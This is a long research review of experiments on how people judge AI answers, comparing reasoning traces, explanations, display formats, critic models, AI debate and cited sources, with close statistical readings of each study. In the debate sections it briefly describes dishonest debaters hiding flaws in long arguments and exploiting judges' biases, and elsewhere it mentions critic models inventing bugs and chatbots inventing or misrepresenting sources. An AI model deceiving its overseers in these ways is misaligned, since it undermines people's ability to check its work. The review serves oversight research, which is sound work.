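Experiments on older AI systems had already found that explanations can persuade people without informing them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had 1,626 people judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone. But people who saw an explanation did no better than people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The explanations made them more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict helped people somewhat when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most readers could spot those mistakes unaided. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues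 in which language models' explanations also made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

Palod and colleagues tested such explanations on problems meant to be too hard for the participants. The problems came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, and DeepSeek R1 had answered them. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the rest came at random from a larger pool.

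The experiment had five conditions, with 25 people in each. One group saw only the answer. A second saw R1's full trace, a third saw a summary of the trace in under 250 words, and a fourth saw a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, with up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote both kinds of explanation from the question and the answer alone.

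In the table, H and F are again the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. F, d′ and c follow from the precision and recall the paper reports.

| Shown with the answer | All answers accepted | H | F | False trust | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.9% | 53.4% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 76.0% | 55.3% | 41.9% | 60.4% | 0.57 | −0.42 |
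| Summary of trace | 58.5% | 64.6% | 52.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Nobody did well. A coin toss would have been right half the time, and the best groups managed 60%.

After each problem, people also said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. Oddly, the highest-rated explanations came from a model that had no part in producing the answer, while the traces R1 wrote while working out the answer were rated lowest. The illusion of explanatory depth may contribute to this result.

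People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they found it unhelpful. They judged less accurately when they found it helpful (55.8% correct, compared with 66.7%). But they rated each trace after giving their verdict, and someone who has just decided that an answer is wrong will probably not call the reasoning helpful, so these figures don't establish that satisfaction with a trace causes worse judgments.

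### Does only the two-sided explanation help?

The results of Palod and colleagues do not support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The paper argues that only the two-sided group accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the group that saw the answer alone, but by the paper's printed acceptance rates, the summary and trace groups did too. The answer-alone group accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones, compared with 66.0% and 51.0% for the summary group and 75.0% and 54.0% for the trace group, whose difference on wrong answers is only 0.2 points. These printed rates differ slightly from those the paper's precision and recall imply. The paper also says that traces and one-sided explanations raised false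 trust above the answer-alone level, but that level, 47.3%, was the highest of the five groups.

Readers distinguished correct from incorrect answers about equally well with a trace (d′ = 0.57) and a two-sided explanation (0.54), and much better than with the answer alone (0.19). The two formats differed mainly in response bias. Readers of a trace leaned further towards accepting answers (c = −0.42) than readers of a two-sided explanation (−0.19), whose leaning was almost the same as that of readers who saw only the answer (−0.18). If this result holds up, it favours the two-sided explanation, which would help readers as much as a trace without making them more inclined to accept.

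The two-sided explanation's lead of 0.35 in d′ over the answer alone may be due to chance. Each group made only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so each d′ has a standard error of about 0.18, and the difference between two groups has one of about 0.25. The lead is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in six. The difference in leaning between the trace and two-sided groups is about 1.8 standard errors. These figures treat every judgment as independent, but each person made eight, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The paper includes no significance tests.

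The printed example suggests why a two-sided text might make people stricter without making them more discerning. The answer to the integral is right, so the model had no real flaw to report. Instead, it listed mistakes that somebody could make, such as mishandling the substitution or getting −1 for a later integral that equals 1. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell these from real objections. If this is typical, a plain warning that half of the answers are wrong might work about as well, but the experiment didn't test this.

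Which text is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Compared with trace readers, two-sided readers accepted about 8 percentage points fewer wrong answers and about 8 points fewer right ones. Half of the answers were wrong, so these differences cancel out and both groups scored 60.4%. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, the trace group would score about 73% and the two-sided group about 66%. The two-sided text would then be better only where accepting a wrong answer does at least nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which could well be true of the painkiller but is unlikely to be true of a film recommendation.

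Results also varied with how well people thought they knew the problem. When they said they knew the answer at once, the answer-only group judged 80.0% correctly and the two-sided group 61.5%, but these cases were rare, and 61.5% could be as few as 8 correct judgments out of 13. On problems that people thought they might solve with more time, the two-sided group was the most accurate, at 64.0%, followed by the trace group at 61.7% and the answer-only group at 47.4%. On problems that people said they could not solve, where they depended most on the text, the trace group had the highest accuracy (58.9%, against 56.7% for the two-sided group) and the lowest false trust (43.9%, against 45.9%), although these differences are again small enough to be chance.

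### Plain text, code and graphs

A better layout might help people who can't check a long block of reasoning. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen et al., 2025) tested this on students at two American universities and analysed the results of 125 of them. Each student checked ten worked solutions to GSM8K problems. Nine contained a planted error, each of a different kind, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a confusion of units. Students decided whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the faulty step.

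One group read plain step-by-step text. A second read interactive text that appeared one step at a time. A third saw the solution as lines of simple code, with a panel that tracked each variable's value. A fourth saw it as a graph, with quantities as boxes and operations as arrows between them. All three interactive versions also showed a summary of the problem beside the solution and gave each variable its own colour.

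| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Code-like | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The first column is weaker evidence than it seems, because a student who rejected all ten solutions without reading them would have scored 90%, more than any of the four groups. Readers of the graph did catch more errors. Their score implies that they rejected at least 84% of the faulty solutions, while readers of plain text rejected at most 82%, however each group judged the correct one. But readers of the graph may have been more inclined to reject any solution, and the experiment could hardly measure false alarms with only one correct solution per student.

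The second column is better evidence. Solutions had four to seven steps, so a student who merely suspected an error would rarely guess which step contained it, and the graph raised this figure by 19 percentage points. But the interactive versions differed from plain text in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show whether the arrows, the colours or the problem summary made the difference. Zhou and colleagues also print the same overall test result, to two decimal places, for verdicts, location and time, which can hardly be right for all three. In their separate pairwise tests, each interactive format beat plain text on verdicts and location, but none of the differences in time was significant.

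The results of another experiment also favoured plain text. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people look for errors planted in GPT-5's reasoning on school maths, logic puzzles and factual questions. They presented the reasoning in six formats. All the final answers were correct before the researchers planted the errors.

| Format | Preferred overall | Faulty step located | False alarms |
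|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

People liked the plan best but located only 57.1% of the errors with it. They most often said the series of smaller problems helped them evaluate critically, although it produced the most false alarms. The false-alarm rates are based on very few judgments because each person searched each format for errors only once, and some of those texts did contain an error. A rate of 7.7% is consistent with 2 false alarms in 26 judgments, and 20.8% with 5 in 24. The gap between plain text and the plan in the share of errors located is wide enough to be harder to attribute to chance.

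The two experiments are compatible. Zhou and colleagues kept the steps the same and changed how they appeared on the screen, while Lim and colleagues gave the model a different prompt for each format, so the reasoning itself changed. A plan or a template gives people more to read before they reach the steps that might contain an error. Colours and arrows help them follow steps they would have to read anyway.

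### Reasoning written for the person who checks it

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) changed both how the model writes its reasoning and how the interface displays it. His system prompts the model to write self-contained steps, each with its goal, its premises and a partial result, so that a user can check one step without remembering the others. Clicking on a step highlights the earlier steps it depends on. A user who finds a mistake can correct that step, and the model then redoes everything after it.

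Eighty people each worked on four GSM8K problems, 37 using the new version and 43 using ordinary step-by-step text. The errors were natural, since Llama 3.3 70B had answered two of the four problems incorrectly on its own. Participants rated the new version significantly easier to use (6.09 against 5.69 on a seven-point scale) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43). Its users judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% for ordinary text, and their feedback led to a correct new answer in 36% of cases, compared with 60%. Neither the difference in judgment nor the difference in feedback was significant.

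The second comparison covers only people who had recognised at least one wrong answer, and the number of such people in each group is more informative than the percentages. They made up 13 of the 37 people with the new format and 24 of the 43 with ordinary text, so about two-thirds of the people with the new format missed both errors, compared with fewer than half of the others. This difference could be chance, and the two groups read different solutions, whose mistakes may not have been equally visible, but the result gives no sign that the format helped.

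Schröppel suggests length as a possible reason. Self-contained steps have to repeat their context, and this repetition and the extra markup made the model's output about three times as long as usual. A format that makes each step easier to check can still make the whole output more work to check.

### What easy sums and planted errors leave out

All three experiments on format relied wholly or partly on school maths, which most adults can usually do. Like the mazes in the earlier experiments, such problems test whether an aid saves effort for people who already know enough, but can't show whether a graph helps someone who doesn't know enough to judge any single step. The exam problems did test people without that knowledge, but only with blocks of text, and even with the best text people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

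Planted errors also tend to be the kind that are easy to score. Each faulty solution contained one mistake in one place, so the researchers could tell whether people had found it. Suppose the chatbot's advice about the painkiller assumes that the man's kidneys are healthy. Every arrow in a graph of that reasoning could be correct and the conclusion could still be dangerous, because the mistake is in the initial assumption, which he has no way to check.

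The texts were also short. The maths solutions had a handful of steps, while a model's trace for one hard problem can fill a page or more, and the record of an agent working for several hours is far longer. Layout might matter more at that length because nobody can hold so many steps in mind, or less if people give up before they reach the error.

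## Opposing arguments, critiques and debate

An evaluator who can't find a mistake in an AI's answer may still recognise it when somebody points it out. Some interfaces therefore show objections to the answer as well as reasons for it.

An interface can show a case for each possible answer, side by side. For example, a man with high blood pressure would read one argument that a painkiller is safe for him and another that it isn't, and neither argument would respond to the other. Palod and colleagues tested a version of this, called a two-sided explanation.

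Another approach is to add a critic, a model that lists the flaws in a finished answer, often attaching each comment to the relevant passage. For example, a critic might write next to the sentence about short-term use that the answer assumes healthy kidneys.

In a debate, two copies of a model take opposite sides and reply to each other over several rounds, and then a judge decides who is right. If the question were whether a man should take a painkiller, the debater arguing against it could bring up the risk to his kidneys. The other could reply that the risk from a few days' use is small, and the first could ask for evidence. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this format in 2018, hoping that judges' verdicts on debates would be a better signal for training AI systems than their verdicts on answers alone.

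### Why an objection should be easier to judge than an answer

These formats all assume that it is easier to check an objection than to think of it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bug in a program, which is easier to confirm than to find. Debate relies on the stronger assumption that the debater with the true answer has the easier job. A liar has to keep a whole story consistent with the facts, while the opponent only has to expose one contradiction.

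The assumption fails when the judge can't tell a real objection from a false one. Suppose a critic correctly tells the man that some blood-pressure tablets and painkillers can strain the kidneys when taken together, but also falsely claims that the painkiller will stop his tablets from dissolving. The two objections would sound equally plausible to him.

Critique and debate also fail when the models miss the flaw themselves, which is likely if the critic or opposing debater is a copy of the model that made the mistake. Even a model that detects a flaw may not put it into words. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at identifying poor summaries than at writing criticisms that showed what was wrong with them, and this gap did not shrink as the models got larger.

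Debate can also fail when a dishonest debater builds an argument so long that the honest one can't find the flawed step. If a debate is between two wrong answers, the judge has no good option, whereas a critic can object to any answer.

### Reading the case for each answer

Recchia and colleagues tested side-by-side arguments for opposing answers on 192 people. Each person answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language that very few people know. They could consult an old chatbot based on GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers tested it beforehand. People gave their own answer, questioned the chatbot freely, and then answered again. Half also read the chatbot's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

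People were right 55% of the time before they talked to the chatbot and 71% afterwards, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its original answer. Those who read both cases scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Reading both cases improved accuracy on the questions that the AI had got wrong, with no sign of a matching loss on the others. This is compatible with the weak overall result because only a quarter of the questions were of this kind, so a gain of 16 percentage points on them would add only four points overall. But each person saw just one such question, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

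The people who read both cases had a worse Brier score than the other group (0.376 versus 0.329). Both figures are above the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%, so the paper probably adds up the error for both answers, which doubles the scale. The other group scored better because it deferred to the AI more confidently, as described earlier. Any aid that makes people doubt a mostly accurate AI is likely to worsen their scores in the same way.

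Of the 192 people, 72 reached the right answer to the question the AI had got wrong. In 20 of these cases, the AI switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people got it to contradict itself, worked out the right answer from its various replies, or both. A more capable model would probably contradict itself less often, so this method may stop working.

In the second study, people had much more time and could search the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer and its argument, then spent about 20 minutes per question on research. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, for example, one suggestion was to look up the exact meaning of "klaku". The lists did not help, as people with a list scored 73%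 and people without one scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 75%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Recchia and colleagues found that people were more confident in an AI's answer after doing research, even when the answer was wrong. This was still true in the second wave of the study, where each correct answer earned a $15 bonus. The researchers attribute the increase in confidence to confirmation bias. Most of the statements in a wrong argument may be true, and someone who looks them up one by one may count each true statement as support for the conclusion.

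That explanation is plausible, but the ten people who only searched the web, without seeing the AI's answer, did about as well on average. If seeing the answer first had badly distorted people's research, this group should have done better. However, their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 people in the main study, so ten people are too few to settle the matter. Another possibility is that, on some of the questions, the easiest evidence to find misleads both people and models.

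### What critics find and what they invent

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise short summaries. In one example, the summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's criticism was that the setting was a video game. The researchers then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with up to eight of the model's criticisms, which they could adopt with a click.

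Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their writers had planted to mislead readers. People found it 45% of the time with the critic's help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the criticisms valid when people had help and 73% when they didn't, so people were not accepting the model's suggestions indiscriminately. But people made more criticisms with help. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.4. All of these summaries were flawed, so the comparison can't show how often the critic would lead people to reject a good one.

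*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) presented CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to review code. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and ranked several critiques of the result. The training then rewarded the model for critiques of the kind that ranked well. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' experience programming in Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On code with natural errors, contractors preferred the model's critique to a human one 63% of the time.

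CriticGPT invented bugs much more often than people did. Its longer critiques identified more real bugs but also contained more invented ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know what balance would be best for training. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some. Their reviews were about as thorough as the model's own and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than reviews people wrote alone.

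The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings 6% of the time. This comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% comes from a separate check without that selection. Some contractors may also have believed the critique too readily, and the researchers had no answer key to check their judgments against.

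Later experiments on code review have been less encouraging. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 experienced developers review small programs with planted problems. Some started from scratch and others from a review by GPT-4.

Developers kept an average of 7.1 of the 8.8 issues in GPT-4's reviews. They reported more issues than developers who worked alone (11.8, compared with 7.7), but the additional ones were mostly minor. Both groups found a median of 50% of the planted problems. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of these on average, so the developers who had them found very few others. These developers mostly looked at the code GPT-4 had flagged. Across all their reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the group working alone.

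In a third condition, the developers received a review that listed every planted problem and nothing else. They usually kept all of it, but took as long as people working alone because they still had to check each comment against the code. So even a perfect critic may improve a review without making it faster. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in industry, citing a study of 4,335 pull requests. Developers in that study acted on many automated comments but complained of faulty and irrelevant ones, and the average request took longer to close.

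Giving several reviewers the same critique may also make their opinions less independent. In a very small trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique of it. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A reader might mistake the new scores for four independent judgments.

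If a critique is too hard to judge, another model could criticise it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, with 32 graduates and maths and English exam questions that were too hard for most of them. The participants saw two AI answers, sometimes with one or two layers of critiques, and then gave their own answer. In 10 of 12 comparisons, they were right more often than the AI texts they had read, by up to 8.6 percentage points.

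This is one of the few results in which people beat something close to the deferral baseline, but it is fragile. Each test had only 64 questions, so 8.6 points is five or six questions. The researchers also removed every question that the model always got right, where deferring is safest. Adding layers did not reliably help either. In three of the four tests, people did worse with the deepest layer than with the one before it.

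### Debates in front of human judges

Early experiments on debate used reading-comprehension questions. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer them. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, and Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had better results when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In both studies, judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser that was wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

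Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied questions on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In others, a single copy argued for an assigned side. Each format had 448 sessions.

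*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported experiments with 507 people and a range of AI judges. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic passenger flight. The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Each person judged only one question.

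| Experiment | What people read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, debate improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. The paper emphasises a 15.2-point benefit for mainstream judges, but that figure compares debate with the single adviser, and about half of the gap exists because the adviser made their answers less accurate. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of their sessions with an adviser, compared with 8.6% of their debates.

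The gain of 16 points in the experiment by Carro and colleagues is statistically significant but probably overstates the effect. The percentages imply that only 92 people were in this condition, and they happened to start well below chance, which left them more room to improve. People in two other conditions also read a debate on their question before discussing it with other people or with AI models. Across all three conditions, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. The discussions added almost nothing. A vote weighted by each person's confidence did better, at 65%, though the researchers obtained this figure by reanalysing the individual answers.

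The AI judges had mixed results. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. When the researchers instructed the models to hold true or false general beliefs, as the human judges did, debate significantly improved the results of two of the five commercial models. The title's contrast between humans and AI is therefore too strong. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and the commercial models already knew most of these facts.

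Debaters can also win by exploiting human judges' biases, as Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*.

### What debate has to beat

A rough calculation from Rahman and colleagues' results suggests that a single adviser that is wrong half the time is an easy baseline to beat. Judges ended up agreeing with the adviser in about 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong, which gives a d′ (a measure of discernment) of about 0.67. Beforehand, judges were right 61% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6 if they had no leaning either way. The adviser therefore made them more inclined to accept its side but hardly improved their discernment. Debate did improve it, since 70.1% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 1.05.

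But people would have matched debate's 70.1% with an adviser that was right about 70% of the time, if they had kept accepting its answers at the same rates. With a more accurate adviser, they would have done better than with debate, and better still by accepting every answer. The acceptance rates might change with a more reliable adviser, though perhaps not by much. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, where the AI was right 75% of the time, people's final answers matched the AI's on about 82% of the questions it got right and 63% of those it got wrong.

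Comparing people's answers after a debate with their unaided answers is more informative, and debate does well by this measure in both recent experiments. This shows that people learned something from the debate, but not that they needed one, because a short factual article might have taught them as much.

Debate compares least favorably with deferring to a model's answer. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, all five commercial models chose the right claim between 85% and 93% of the time before they read any debate. People who had copied one of these models' answers would have beaten the human judges of debates by nearly 30 percentage points. Debate can still be useful, because its purpose is to supervise models that nobody can yet safely defer to, and it at least guarantees that someone argues for the other side.

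A fairer test for everyday use would let the single adviser choose its own answer, as a chatbot does. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method outperformed such an adviser with human judges and a leading model as the adviser. Carro and colleagues didn't run this test either, because their adviser argued for the true and the false claim equally often.

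## Sources and quoted evidence

Models write explanations, critiques and debates, but someone else usually wrote the sources an AI cites, often before anyone asked the question. A source can therefore contradict the answer that cites it. This helps evaluators only if they read the source and it is relevant to the question.

### From a bare link to a summary

Interfaces present sources in several forms, and the work left to the evaluator depends on the form. Suppose the chatbot uses a drug trial to support its advice about the painkiller.

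| What the interface shows | What the man still has to do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A bare link | Open the article, find the relevant part and interpret it | The article doesn't exist or is about something else |
| A link with a quotation | Judge whether the quotation supports the advice | The chatbot has changed the wording, or the next sentence limits the result to healthy adults |
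| Passages that a search picked out | Read a few paragraphs and decide whether they settle the question | The search missed the paragraph that contradicts the advice |
| The full article | Find the relevant part and interpret it | He runs out of time or misunderstands the statistics |
| An AI summary of the article | Decide whether to believe the summary | The summary misstates the article or leaves out a warning |

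*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that chatbots sometimes invent sources or misrepresent the ones they link to. Anyone who tries to open an invented article can easily detect the problem. Noticing that a real article doesn't support the answer is harder, because it takes reading and some knowledge of the subject. Software can check that a quotation appears word for word on a web page, but this doesn't show that the page is reliable or the quotation relevant.

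None of these forms shows the man which trials the chatbot left out. With the summary, as with an explanation, he is also reading a model's account of why he should believe the answer.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared several of these forms using 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the correct answer.

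The researchers also trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. They used the share of remaining runs with that verdict as the AI's confidence. If 20 of 33 usable runs produced the verdict "accurate", the final verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

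The AI's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time. Crowd workers who could search the web but had no help from the AI were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when the researchers used the workers' majority verdict on each sentence. Accepting every AI verdict would therefore have been more accurate than relying on these workers.

But the AI was much less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people's majority votes. The researchers therefore tried confidence-based routing, accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and sending the other items to people. This raised accuracy over the whole set to 89.3%, a small but significant improvement on the AI alone.

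Routing also limits how much people can contribute. The percentages imply that the AI was wrong about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that people never saw, so perfect judgment on the other 280 would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which probably makes routing look slightly better than it would on new ones. But a range of other thresholds also gave an improvement, so the benefit doesn't depend on using exactly 62%.

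### Ten displays and 280 doubtful sentences

The researchers then tested whether the AI's work could help people judge the sentences the AI was unsure about. They divided crowd workers into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group had no aid. A second saw the AI's web searches and their results, and a third also saw the quotations the AI had selected, which software had checked against the pages. Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. All the displays warned that the information could be misleading.

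Search results with quotations were the only display that significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 67.3% in the unaided group to 73.3%. The paper also gives 69.3% for the unaided group, but only 67.3% is consistent with its separate results for correct and incorrect AI verdicts. The table compares this display with one that added reasoning and verdicts.

| Shown with the sentence | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | d′ | c |
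|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| The same with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

The 45% and the last two columns can be calculated from the paper's other figures. H is how often people's judgments matched the AI's verdicts when the AI was right, and F is how often they matched when it was wrong. Both measures apply whether or not people saw the verdicts.

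Quotations helped people when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but people accepted more than half of its wrong verdicts. Quotations mainly made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while verdicts mainly made them more likely to agree with the AI. Showing a verdict and confidence score without reasoning also caused significant overreliance.

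An AI can reach a wrong verdict from good evidence, for example by finding the right web page and misreading it. A person who sees only the quotation can still read it correctly, because they aren't shown the reasoning that contains the AI's misreading.

The other two displays made no detectable difference. People who saw only search results scored 68.7%, and those who saw opposing arguments scored 64.9%. The opposing arguments were twice as long as any other display, and people may have ignored them.

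The evidence that quotations help (p = 0.023) is much weaker than the evidence that reasoning with verdicts leads to overreliance (p < 0.001). The researchers compared each of nine displays with having no aid, so even if none of them worked, chance would produce at least one result as strong as the one for quotations in roughly one experiment in five. Quotations also did not significantly outperform most of the other displays.

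These results apply to the sentences left over after routing, where the AI's verdict was only slightly better than chance. On sentences where the AI was more confident, some displays with verdicts helped people more than quotations did. Jain and colleagues therefore recommend testing an aid on the cases people will actually receive.

People also took longer with every display than without one. In a separate test, the researchers offered people a bonus worth an hour's pay if they were right at least 80% of the time, but they still followed wrong verdicts. Higher pay had reduced overreliance in the maze experiments, where extra effort was enough to expose a mistake.

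### What happened when people got better at the task

The groups were too small for useful majority votes, so the researchers repeated the quotation display with 264 people, including many who had taken part before. Their majority votes were right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave the paper's best overall result:

| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
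|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| Routing to people without an aid | 89.3% |
| Routing to people with search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The comparison between the last two rows is unfair because the unaided votes came from the first experiment, when people were new to the task. The researchers later ran another wave with the same pool of workers, who were by then more practised. Unaided individuals scored 74.1% on the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Overall accuracy was 90.3% when the doubtful sentences were routed to unaided people and 90.5% when those people also saw quotations. Much of the apparent two-point benefit may therefore have come from practice, which Jain and colleagues also suggest as a possible reason for the high scores.

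Practised people did worse when they saw the AI's complete output, including its reasoning, verdicts and confidence. On the doubtful sentences, 70.0% of their judgments were right, compared with 74.1% for unaided people. This is plausible because the AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so the better people became, the more following it could reduce their accuracy. An organisation that tested this display only on new reviewers could miss the harm it later does to experienced ones.

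### Links to pages that contradict the answer

Jain and colleagues showed people quotations, but commercial chatbots often provide only links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

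| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | −0.17 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 0.10 |

The last two columns follow from the acceptance rates. Discrimination was negative without links because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so wrong answers tended to seem more plausible than right ones.

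Links made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, while explanations made them accept more of both. But even with links, people did little better than chance and accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. Links also made people more confident in their final answers, including when Theta was wrong.

The best display again depends on how often the AI is right. If these acceptance rates stayed the same and the AI were right 90% of the time, people would score about 74% with both aids and 69% with links alone. Links alone would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

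The experiment's design also favoured links. The linked pages were all real and relevant, and tended to be accurate. The researchers took the explanations from ChatGPT and the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine, so a wrong answer often appeared beside pages that contradicted it. A chatbot that got its answer from a mistaken web page would probably link to that page, and a person who opened it would find support for the mistake.

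People opened a link in only 26% of the cases that had links, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People chose whether to open links, so the difference may partly reflect that those who did were more careful or already doubtful. Even among those who opened a link, 63% of final answers agreed with Theta's mistake.

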